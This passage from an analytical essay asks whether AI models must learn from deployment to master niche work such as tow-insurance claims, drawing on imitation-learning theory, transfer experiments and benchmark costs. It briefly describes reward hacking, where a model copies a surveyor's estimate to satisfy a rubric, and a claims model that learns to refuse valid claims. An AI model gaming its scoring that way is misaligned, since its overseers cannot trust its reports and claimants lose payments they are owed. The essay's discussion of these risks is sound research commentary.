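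Suppose the learner sees *n* complete cases and the total payoff from a case lies between 0 and *R*. If it chooses among *M* possible policies (complete ways of working), then with probability 1 − *δ* it falls short of the expert by at most 8*R* × log(2*M*/*δ*) / *n*. The number of decisions doesn't appear in this formula, so if each case has a single payoff at the end, the learner needs no more examples when cases are longer. If every decision has its own payoff, *R* grows with the number of decisions, and the learner needs twice as many examples when cases are twice as long, compared with four times as many in the older analysis.

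The proof compares whole cases, with the expert and the learner each working on an identical copy of a claim. They face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether we follow the expert's copy or the learner's. The expert's files therefore contain evidence about how the learner will do by itself.

By the new result, a learner needs fewer expert cases than theorists had thought to make disagreement with the expert rare. The earlier arithmetic still holds, though. A learner that errs in 0.5% of the expert's situations may still disagree with her at some point in up to 20% of claims, and if one disagreement can ruin all 40 decisions in a claim, the expected loss can still reach 8 decisions per claim.

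It holds under three conditions, which suit tow claims to different degrees:

- **The learner uses the same parameters for every decision.** Language models do.
- **The expert always makes the same choice in the same situation.** Real adjusters don't. When the expert's choices vary, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of *n* instead of *n*, and the number of examples needed can grow with *T*² again. But correction by the expert doesn't generally avoid this problem either.
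- **The expert's policy is one the learner could represent.** This is the doubtful one. If the adjuster reacted to a surveyor's hesitation on the telephone, no policy that reads only the file can reproduce her choices. On one measure of this misfit, the extra factor of *T* returns and more files don't remove it, although on a stricter measure it stays away.

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method using expert corrections can do better in every case. Their experiments fit the theory. Longer episodes didn't make imitation noticeably worse for a simulated walking figure or in the Atari game BeamRider, but they did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert. The imitator always had the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed that the doubtful condition held, but a developer training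 a model on an adjuster's files can't be sure that it does.

Foster and colleagues also constructed problems in which interaction helps greatly. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a poor first move is easy to repair, so a learner can learn the repair instead. In another, a situation the expert never enters would reveal exactly how she works, but only to a learner that deliberately enters it. In a third, the expert says how much worse each alternative would have been, which helps only if she does so for situations the learner itself has reached. They call some of these examples contrived but expect interaction to help in practice, in ways that depend on the problem.

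Compounding error is therefore still a good reason to want feedback on a learner's own work, though a weaker one than it seemed in 2010. This reason is strongest when the expert acts on information missing from her records.

### Correction can come before release

These results don't require the learner to be in real use. DAgger needs an expert who will say what she would have done and a place where the learner can make mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., and it did better than earlier methods in both. In Mario, the expert was a planning program.

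A developer could do something similar for tow claims. The model would handle invented claims from start to finish while someone played the tug's owner. Retired adjusters would mark what they would have done at each point, including after the model had sent a foolish letter. This is more demanding than grading proposed settlements because the adjusters also have to work out how to respond to the model's earlier mistakes. Five claims a round for 40 rounds, with 40 decisions in each claim, would require 8,000 expert judgements. An insurer might find it cheaper to let the model draft real letters and have staff correct them, but the lower cost wouldn't show that the model needs deployment to learn.

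The quality of the practice also matters. If the person playing the tug's owner gives in more easily than real owners, the model will practise on situations that rarely occur and miss common ones. The developer then needs to know how a model trained in one setting will perform in another.

### Moving a rule from one field to another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put a limit on how much worse a rule can do when it moves. Their example was a spam filter trained on some people's email and used on a new person's. For the tow adjuster, suppose a model has learned from ordinary ship claims to answer one yes-or-no question, whether heavy weather caused the damage. Then:

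error on tow claims ≤ error on ordinary claims + ½*d* + *λ*

The term *d* measures the distance between the two fields. Two rules may disagree more often on tow claims than on ordinary claims, or the reverse, and *d* is twice the largest such difference for any pair of rules the learner could have chosen. The term *λ* is the lowest total error, on ordinary claims plus tow claims, that any one of these rules can achieve. The result assumes that claims in each field are independent draws from a fixed distribution. When the developer estimates *d* from samples, the limit also includes an allowance for sampling error.

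The limit follows from combining three inequalities. On tow claims, the learned rule's error is at most the best joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher than the rate on ordinary claims, where it is at most the sum of the two rules' errors.

If the model is wrong on 4% of ordinary claims, and ½*d* and *λ* are 10 and 6 percentage points, its error rate on tow claims is at most 4 + 10 + 6 = 20%. A developer can estimate *d* from files without known answers, by training a second model to distinguish the two kinds of claim, but estimating *λ* requires tow claims with known answers.

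A high upper limit means that the theory can't guarantee a low error, not that the model needs data from the new field. The true error in this example might be 2%. For large models, the limit will often be too high to be useful. A flexible model can treat tows as a special case, which keeps *λ* small. But the same flexibility means that some pair of its possible rules will disagree on almost every tow claim and almost no others, which pushes ½*d* towards 1. Any error rate is then consistent with the formula, and only experiments can show how well a language model's skills carry over.

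In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered a learner that has answers for the old field but only unanswered cases from the new one. They showed that the learner has no guarantee of success in the new field unless the two fields are close and one rule works well in both. Neither condition is enough alone, even if any given case has the same right answer in both fields.

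Their simplest example is a row of points along a line, alternating between the old field and the new. The correct answer is 0 at every old point and 1 at every new point. The two sets of points cover almost the same stretch of the line, so by this measure the fields are very close. A learner that knows only the old answers will reasonably answer 0 everywhere and get the new points wrong. It can't detect this error from its data, which would look identical if the new answers were also 0. Whatever it answers at the new points, its error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more.

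Giving more weight to the most relevant training cases, such as ordinary claims that resemble tows, doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, this changes the learned rule from always wrong in the new field to almost always right, and in another it does the reverse. It may be impossible to tell from the learner's data which example applies.

These theorems come closer than the upper limit to showing that a model needs something from the new field. But they describe the worst case, and tow claims may not resemble the alternating points. The learner in the theorems lacks answers, which an insurer could supply from settled files or by asking a retired adjuster. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues showed how to combine a few answered cases from the new field with many from the old, giving each group a weight that depends on the distance between the fields and the number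 of cases. Unlike the learner in the theorems, a language model can also read a manual that states the rule.

### What past decisions can't show

Settled files show what happened after the decisions adjusters made, but not what would have happened if they had chosen an option they rejected.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the relevant condition coverage. For each action in a given situation, they divide how often the best policy would take it by how often it appears in the records. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient, *k*. If the best policy would send a diver to inspect the hull in 20% of disputed claims, and the insurer's adjusters did so in 2%, the ratio for that action is 10. If they never sent a diver, it is infinite.

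According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner can find the best policy from fixed records if and only if *k* is finite. With *S* possible situations and *T* decisions in each case, a learner can get within *g* of the best policy using a number of records proportional to *S* × *T*² × *k* / *g*². If coverage is ten times worse, that number is ten times larger. If *k* is infinite, no method can guarantee doing better than the people who made the records.

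That formula suits problems with a manageable list of situations. No two tow claims are quite alike, so a learner has to generalise from one to another. Coverage alone then no longer gives a guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a learner with good coverage can still need an unreasonable number of records, even if it can represent the true long-run value of each action. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a guarantee with a reasonable number, but only under a further assumption about the value estimates the learner can choose from.

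This gives some support to Patel's claim that some skills can be learned only in deployment. If the insurer has always settled with tug owners and never gone to arbitration, a model can't learn from its files what arbitration would have recovered. But this limit applies to outperforming the people in the records. If the goal is to match them, the ratio is 1 everywhere, because the target behavior is the recorded behavior. Missing coverage is therefore less of an obstacle to matching them than to outperforming them. The model could still make mistakes that lead to situations missing from the files, which brings back the problem of compounding error.

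If a firm's files contain no arbitrations, deploying a model there will fill that gap only if the model tries something new. A model that follows the firm's existing practice will produce another year of files without arbitrations. Few insurers would let a model arbitrate a $2 million dispute as an experiment, and many would rather hire a lawyer who had already arbitrated a few.

### Knowledge that never reaches the files

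In the formal results, the learner either has a piece of information or lacks it. Economists and philosophers have said more about why it may be missing. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much useful knowledge concerns the particular circumstances of time and place rather than general scientific rules, and that almost everyone has some that others lack. A tow adjuster may know that one breaker's yard is short of cash this month and will take a low offer, which nobody could have put in a training set last year.

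This is a strong argument for giving a model current local information, but a weaker one for making it learn from its own work. The adjuster could tell the model about the yard in one sentence. The kind of knowledge Hayek described also often goes out of date quickly, so it belongs in a session or an external memory more than in the weights.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that is harder to pass on, and summed up the idea by saying that we know more than we can tell. People usually acquire it by practice. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that senior lawyers advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts and looking up precedents. This example describes how people learn the skill, but it doesn't show that practice is the only way to learn it.

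Sometimes people can be taught what others learned from their own work. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses who looked after newborn babies in intensive care. The nurses could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were noticing, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. After nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, researchers turned them into a training programme for new nurses.

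A few of the signs were the opposite of those in adults. A rule learned from adult patients could therefore have been worse than useless for newborns, like the rule learned from the old points on the line. Interviews with experienced nurses solved this, so new nurses didn't have to rediscover the signs by missing infections. A developer could question tow adjusters in the same way about the plates they had judged correctly and those they had misjudged. This wouldn't capture everything they know, but an expert's inability to explain her judgement when first asked is poor evidence that a model can learn it only by doing her job.

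### When experience produces skill

Kahneman, who had long studied experts' errors, and Klein, who had long studied their successes, were surprised to find that they mostly agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to contain valid cues, or signs reliably connected with what will happen, and the person has to have had enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate, which is possible only if the task is predictable.

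A burning building usually shows warning signs before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to recognise them. A stock trader is in a worse position because the price already reflects any valid public information. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein report a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that sorted professions by whether experienced members performed well. Livestock judges, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors didn't. Auditors appeared on both lists because they can be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for members of a profession to be good at some tasks and poor at others.

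The tow adjuster's job is probably mixed too. When she judges that a plate buckled because of old corrosion, thickness readings can show within days whether she was right, and the physical signs are the same from one hull to the next. When she decides whether to pursue the tug's owner, the result comes late and depends partly on who the arbitrator is. A model could therefore learn a good deal from deployment about diagnosing corrosion, but very little about when to pursue an owner, however long it stayed in use.

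Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. A claims model could have a milder version of this problem. If it refuses a valid claim and the dock's owner gives up, the file closes at no cost and the refusal looks like a success. A model that trained on such outcomes would learn to refuse more claims.

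If people learn little from outcomes in a field, a deployed model will therefore usually learn little from them too. More data can't make up for a lack of valid cues. But people may also fail to learn because they see too few cases or apply what they know inconsistently, and a model that pools the experience of many firms might do better. Kahneman and Klein describe a review by the psychologist Paul Meehl of about 20 studies, in almost all of which simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. Pooling helps less in a field as small as tow insurance.

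Inconsistency is easier to remove, and removing it requires no outcome data. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and he fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied each clinician's approach more consistently. Test scores are far simpler than tow claims, but a model has a lower standard to match where practitioners learn little from experience. A model trained before release on adjusters' past decisions might choose which tug owners to pursue about as well as the adjusters do, though there would be little evidence that either chose well.

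## Experiments on whether trained skills carry over to new fields

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model on some tasks and test whether it gets better at others. If practice in one field raises scores in unrelated fields, as Amodei expects, a developer can prepare a model for tow claims without training it on any. Otherwise, someone has to build practice tasks for tow claims, or the model has to learn from real work.

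### Training in one environment and testing in four others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text-based environments. They trained each model in one environment at a time, then tested it in all five. In WebShop, the model finds and buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld consists of household chores, and in BabyAI the model moves around a grid.

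Both models improved enormously where they had practised. After training in ALFWorld, the smaller model's score there rose from 13.2 to 91.8 out of 100, a gain of 78.6 points. Its average gain in the other four environments was 4.9 points. The larger model's results followed a similar pattern:

| Trained in | Gain there | Average change in the other four | Largest gain elsewhere | Largest loss elsewhere |
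|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | none |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

On average, the smaller model gained 50.7 points where it had practised and 3.3 elsewhere. The larger model gained 41.5 and 3.4 points, respectively.

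The model's largest gain in an environment it had not practised in was on WebShop, where its score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, it tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, which returned irrelevant products. Practice in SearchQA taught it to search for the key details.

Training in BabyAI cut the same score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. This can't fully explain the drop, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. A developer would have had trouble predicting either result.

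Skills carried over much better within one environment. Training the larger model on only the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. This is encouraging for some niche fields, whose work may be more like a harder task in a familiar environment than a new environment. For example, practice on ordinary ship claims could help a great deal with tow claims if an insurer handles both in the same system, with similar policies and survey reports.

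Amodei's argument relies on training across many environments, so an experiment with a single training environment can't test it. Xi and colleagues came closer when they trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, and tested it in the other three. Training in WebShop alone had raised its TextCraft score by 7.1 points, and adding a second environment after WebShop increased the gain to between 10.1 and 15.6 points. But every pair that began with TextCraft lowered the model's ALFWorld score. The order also mattered, since training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Leading developers use thousands of environments, so these results from two give Amodei's argument slight support at best.

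Training in a new environment usually did little damage to skills the model had already learned. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than one trained only there, and its WebShop score fell by just 0.2 points. So even if skills transfer poorly, a developer may be able to train a model in one profession after another, provided that someone builds a training environment for each.

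### A simulated company

Household chores and grids are far from professional work. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a much larger open model with 357 billion parameters, as a customer support agent in a simulated company that sells computer parts. The model has 23 tools for searching and changing more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, some of which are incomplete or contradictory.

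For each task, experts wrote a rubric, a list of specific points that a good answer must satisfy. For example, the answer might have to identify a power supply as too weak for the customer's graphics card. A second language model checked each answer against the rubric, and the share of points satisfied became the reward.

The researchers trained the model on 1,000 tasks in one pass, with 16 attempts at each, and tested it on another 150. The share of test tasks on which the model met every requirement rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, or about 17 more tasks. That put it slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which had been much stronger than it before the training. But the test tasks came from the same simulated company as the training tasks, so this result shows only that the model improved at the job it had practised.

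It also improved on tests from outside the company. On τ²-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service for a different shop, its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks such as grading coursework and managing servers, its score rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, so the model still failed about three quarters of its attempts. The share of Toolathlon tasks that it completed in all three runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

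Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's varied and difficult tasks, expert-written rubrics, and realistic workflows. They think the model learned general working habits, such as doing steps in the right order and comparing dates explicitly. They report that the Toolathlon gains were broadest on tasks with a similar structure, whatever the subject, but they give scores by category only for the trained model, so this claim is hard to check. If they are right, training in a computer shop could help a model spot that a notice of claim went to the tug's owner too late, but it wouldn't help the model tell heavy-weather damage from old corrosion.

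This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers trained one model and left comparing their environment with a cruder one to future work. They also work for Surge AI, a company that sells training environments and benefits if buyers believe good ones teach general skills.

The model's gain on Toolathlon was more than half its gain in the simulated company, whereas the models trained by Xi and colleagues gained less than a tenth as much elsewhere as where they had practised. The comparison is rough because the tests use different scales. The larger model may have generalised better, but the simulated company also has more in common with the outside tests, which all involve calling software tools correctly.

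### Training on work without a single right answer

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on work that a program can't mark, such as a letter to the tug's owner. Several studies from 2026 test whether this training helps with other tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one that used expert-written rubrics to train models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions. The models also improved on tests of multi-step work that they had not been trained on.

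Other experiments found smaller gains. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions with rubrics raised its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also reports gains on outside tests after training on scientific documents, with the largest on GPQA and smaller ones in mathematics. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained to follow instructions improved slightly on a separate test of that skill, but a difference at least that large would appear about 28% of the time if the training had no effect.

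The three smaller studies measure transfer from rubric-scored work to questions with definite answers. Amodei's argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from work that a program can score to work that is hard to score. If a model gets better at science questions after writing science essays, we learn little about whether practice on spreadsheets would help it decide whether to settle a case.

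The scorer also has to work in the new field. In *Small Language Models as Judges*, a scorer trained on science rubrics agreed fairly well with the correct marks on medical rubrics, but less well than a scorer trained on medicine. A developer who used a scorer from ordinary ship claims to train a model on tow claims might therefore reward bad answers and teach the model to give them.

### What small open models can show

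The companies with the most capable models publish little about transfer. Outside researchers can't retrain those models, so they use open ones, which are usually much smaller. Their experiments can show that a problem is possible, for example that practice in one environment can teach a habit that does harm in another. Developers of larger models would be wise to check for it.

The effect may be larger in leading models. A 7-billion-parameter model has learned much less in pretraining, so it has less to connect a new skill to. Researchers also usually train it in one environment, whereas a leading developer uses a great many. On the other hand, Xi and colleagues found almost the same average gain in unpractised environments for their 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, so their data show no sign that transfer improves with size. But such a narrow range is very weak evidence about models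 a hundred times larger.

High scores on finished products don't show whether skills carry over to new fields either. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims leading results in professional work and computer use, but Sutskever's doubt about training tasks that resemble the tests applies here too. To measure transfer, a developer would have to withhold a whole profession from training and then test the model on it. Developers have a commercial reason not to do this, since the withheld data might improve the product.

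Scale AI supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, so it sees more than outside researchers do. Chetan Rane, who leads its work on products for agents and training environments, said there was proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). To train a model to use banking websites, for instance, developers have to build copies of the sites that allow for almost every step the model might take.

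Rane also said that models from different companies were diverging more than they had a year before, as some companies concentrated on code and others on office or consumer work. This is consistent with limited transfer, because if practice in one field improved all the others about equally, a company's choice of field would matter much less. But he gave no measurements, he was speaking in February 2026, and Scale AI benefits from poor transfer because customers then need more environments.

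### How developers obtain practice tasks for a profession

Building tasks for AI to practise a profession's work takes both engineers and practitioners. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes how engineers build the environment, often by copying a website or an office application. Lawyers, doctors or accountants then describe the work, write tasks and model answers, and specify how to score an attempt. Specialist firms such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit these professionals.

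For tow claims, engineers would copy an insurer's claims system and fill it with invented policies, emails and survey reports. An adjuster would write a task, perhaps settling a claim on a dry dock with two conflicting surveys, and supply a reasoned settlement and a rubric. A second adjuster should then solve the task without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved.

The task also has to be the right difficulty, so that the model's attempts don't all get the same score. Chris Barber and JS Denain collected information from 18 people in this industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. Several said they want a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts.

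Their most common worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. If the tow rubric checks only the final sum, a model can score well by copying the surveyor's estimate without looking at the photographs. One founder said preventing this takes many rounds of revision.

Programming tasks are far easier to supply. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and produced 21,336 usable tasks, each with its own tests. Tow claims have no public archive to search in this way. XLANG Lab had the same difficulty with more common jobs when it built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks. Real workflows are rarely public because they involve confidential data and private software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to rely on, and tasks proposed by a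 language model tended to come with unrealistic files. Trained staff who had learned the software from tutorials and documentation wrote about 90% of the tasks. Such staff might be able to write tasks about expense claims, but probably not about ocean tows.

### What several hundred occupations would cost

According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of their sources put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simpler copies.

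In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) used language models to rate 17,951 tasks from 894 American occupations by how easily a developer could train a model to do them. About 44% of the tasks were physical and scored zero. Insurance claims clerks ranked in the top ten occupations, with 70 points out of 100. These are ratings of short job descriptions, and nobody trained a model to check them, but they suggest that several hundred occupations contain enough desk work to be worth training a model for.

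A rough estimate for 500 occupations depends on four assumptions:

- Each occupation needs 1,000 tasks, the number that Mehta and colleagues used. This makes 500,000 tasks in all.
- A task costs $200 to $2,000 to write and check, which adds up to between $100 million and $1 billion.
- Each occupation needs five new copies of software at $20,000 to $300,000 each, for another $50 million to $750 million.
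- Training uses $2,400 of computing per task, or $1.2 billion. Barber and Denain take this figure from the environment company Mechanize, though Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* presents a few thousand dollars per task as a forecast.

The total is between $1.35 billion and $2.95 billion. Sole rights to a task or environment cost four to five times as much as shared use, so a developer that wanted sole rights to everything might pay close to $10 billion. The largest companies could afford even that. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

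The first assumption is the weakest. After its 1,000 tasks, GLM 4.6 still failed 63% of the tests in its own simulated company, so 1,000 tasks are unlikely to produce a model that can work competently on its own. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks, according to Kourabi and Patel. Writing that many tasks for each of 500 occupations would cost about $2.5 billion to $25 billion.

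The list of 894 occupations is also too coarse for niche fields. For example, it has no separate entry for people who adjust claims on ocean tows. If each of the 500 occupations contains 20 specialties, there are 10,000 fields, and 1,000 tasks for each would cost $2 billion to $20 billion in total. If skills carry over from the main occupation well enough that each specialty needs only 100 tasks of its own, the cost falls to between $200 million and $2 billion. Better transfer would therefore save far more money in niche fields than in common ones, where many customers share the cost of each task.

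For tow claims alone, 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2 million. If each task takes an adjuster four hours, the set would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work from one of the few dozen people who can do it. Finding experts could easily be harder in a field this small, although a founder told Barber and Denain that finding them isn't especially hard and that the real difficulty is managing them.

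### Does a task have to be replayable?

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that money and experts aren't the only limits, because current training needs tasks that can be replayed as well as verified. His example is computer use. It is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item from a shop, yet in June 2026 he saw models improving much more slowly at operating websites and office software than at programming. Developers can't train models on the real websites, because a site like Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model trying the same checkout.

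Patel mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and how much context video takes up. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate copies of applications themselves. His claim therefore implies that progress will start slowly and speed up as these copies become more common.

Models had already improved quickly on short tasks. In March 2026, Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of mostly brief desktop tasks, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and above the human score of 72.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%, but it did far worse on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task requires the model to file an expense claim from messy receipts, notice an email that changes the details partway through, and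 ask the user about an inconsistency.

Epoch AI distinguishes two scores on this test. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the model passes every check. The partial score gives credit for each check it passes, and there are about 27 per task. These are some of the best results so far:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 |
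| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's table, August 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's table, August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with changes to tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, offline tasks only |

The middle two come from Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*. It also has a lower entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.4% full completion, so small differences between models mean little. Steel, which keeps another leaderboard, notes the special conditions for Fable 5.1 and Astra. According to *RSIAgent* (2026), 82 of the full set of 108 tasks are offline.

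The gap between the two scores matters for unsupervised work. Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.7, so it earned about 60% of the credit on average for the tasks it didn't complete. An insurer would need someone to check a claim file that is 60% right before sending it out.

Full completion still more than doubled within a few months, so Patel's description of computer use as slow is already out of date. The increase is consistent with his claim about replayability, because he predicted that good copies of websites would bring fast progress, and developers have been buying copies in large numbers. But it doesn't confirm the claim, because the newer models may owe their gains to better vision, longer training or better handling of long tasks. XLANG Lab found that the models it tested lost track of instructions, missed new messages and guessed when they should have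 asked the user, but rarely failed at basic clicking or coding. Practice in many kinds of environment might correct all three problems.

OSWorld 2.0 also can't measure progress on work that is hard to copy. To make the test repeatable, XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 web services, including an insurance claims portal, so developers can replay every task. A fairer test of Patel's claim would compare replayable skills with equally verifiable skills that developers can't replay, and see whether the replayable ones improve faster.

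The tow adjuster's job contains both kinds of work. Once engineers have copied the claims system and filled it with survey reports, a model can practise finding missing thickness readings as often as its developer likes. The computer-use scores suggest that it could improve at this quickly. They are not evidence that it would improve as quickly at persuading a particular tug owner to pay, where each real attempt changes what the owner will accept next.

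## How models perform in specialised fields without learning from use

Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, but they can give one a specialised task and ask practitioners to judge the result. Such tests show the combined effect of all the developer's training before release, but not which part of it helped. The model carries nothing over from one task to the next. However, its developer may have trained it on earlier customers' sessions, so learning from use may still have contributed to a good score.

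The tests differ most in how much of the job's context they include. Unlike a mathematics problem, a manager's email to an employee rarely contains everything needed to do the task.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems with definite answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The figures come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, which maintains it, corrected the problems in between. On the corrected version, OpenAI also reported 36.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 73.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

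Very few people can solve such problems, so research mathematics is in one sense a niche field. Models became good at this part of it in about 14 months without having to learn on the job. A shortage of practitioners therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model must learn from deployment.

How the models reached this level is less clear. OpenAI credits years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could describe almost any leading model. It doesn't say which problems Astra was trained on, or how many of them it paid mathematicians to write. Astra may have generalised from easier mathematics, or it may have been trained on thousands of problems much like those in the test.

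Either way, mathematics suits current training unusually well. A model can attempt set problems with definite answers repeatedly and have its answers checked. Mathematicians publish most of what they know, and theorems don't vary from one department to another. This kind of mathematics shares only one of the four features that make tow claims a hard case, the shortage of experts.

A mathematician's job also includes deciding what is worth proving, not just solving set problems. OpenAI says that Astra has also helped to solve long-standing open problems, and it has published two of Astra's results on the gaps between prime numbers, so the model's ability isn't confined to test questions. But in the same announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. Data science mostly uses easier mathematics, so difficult reasoning probably isn't what holds the model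 back there.

### Complete briefs in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work closer to ordinary office jobs. Researchers at OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task took an expert about seven hours on average. In one, the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

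Each task comes with a complete brief and any files the model needs. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the model and a human expert. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and the judges agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

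Scores then rose quickly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). That appears to be the latest comparable figure. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra omit GDPval, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists its own version of the test among additional evaluations, outside its main index.

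A model that matches experts three times out of four may sound nearly ready to work alone. But Patwardhan and colleagues' own calculation of the time saved shows how much depends on the remaining cases. They assumed that an expert checks everything the model produces and redoes whatever isn't good enough:

time per task = *m* + *r* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

GPT-5 worked for about 4.5 minutes (*m*), and the expert took 109 minutes to review the result (*r*). 39% of the results were good enough (*w*), and the expert would have taken 404 minutes to do the task alone (*h*). Including the time to redo inadequate results, the total is about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. If nobody had to check or redo anything, the work would go 90 times as fast.

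With the same times and a success rate of 74%, the expert would work about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the model never failed, she would work only about 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend nearly two hours reviewing each result. Most of the possible saving would come from skipping that review, and GDPval doesn't measure whether skipping it would be safe.

Some failures were serious. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would do real harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic results made up slightly less than 2% of its work. At that rate, an insurer with 300 tow claims a year could expect five or six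 catastrophic results. The time calculation leaves out the harm these mistakes would do, and a rising average doesn't show whether they have become rarer.

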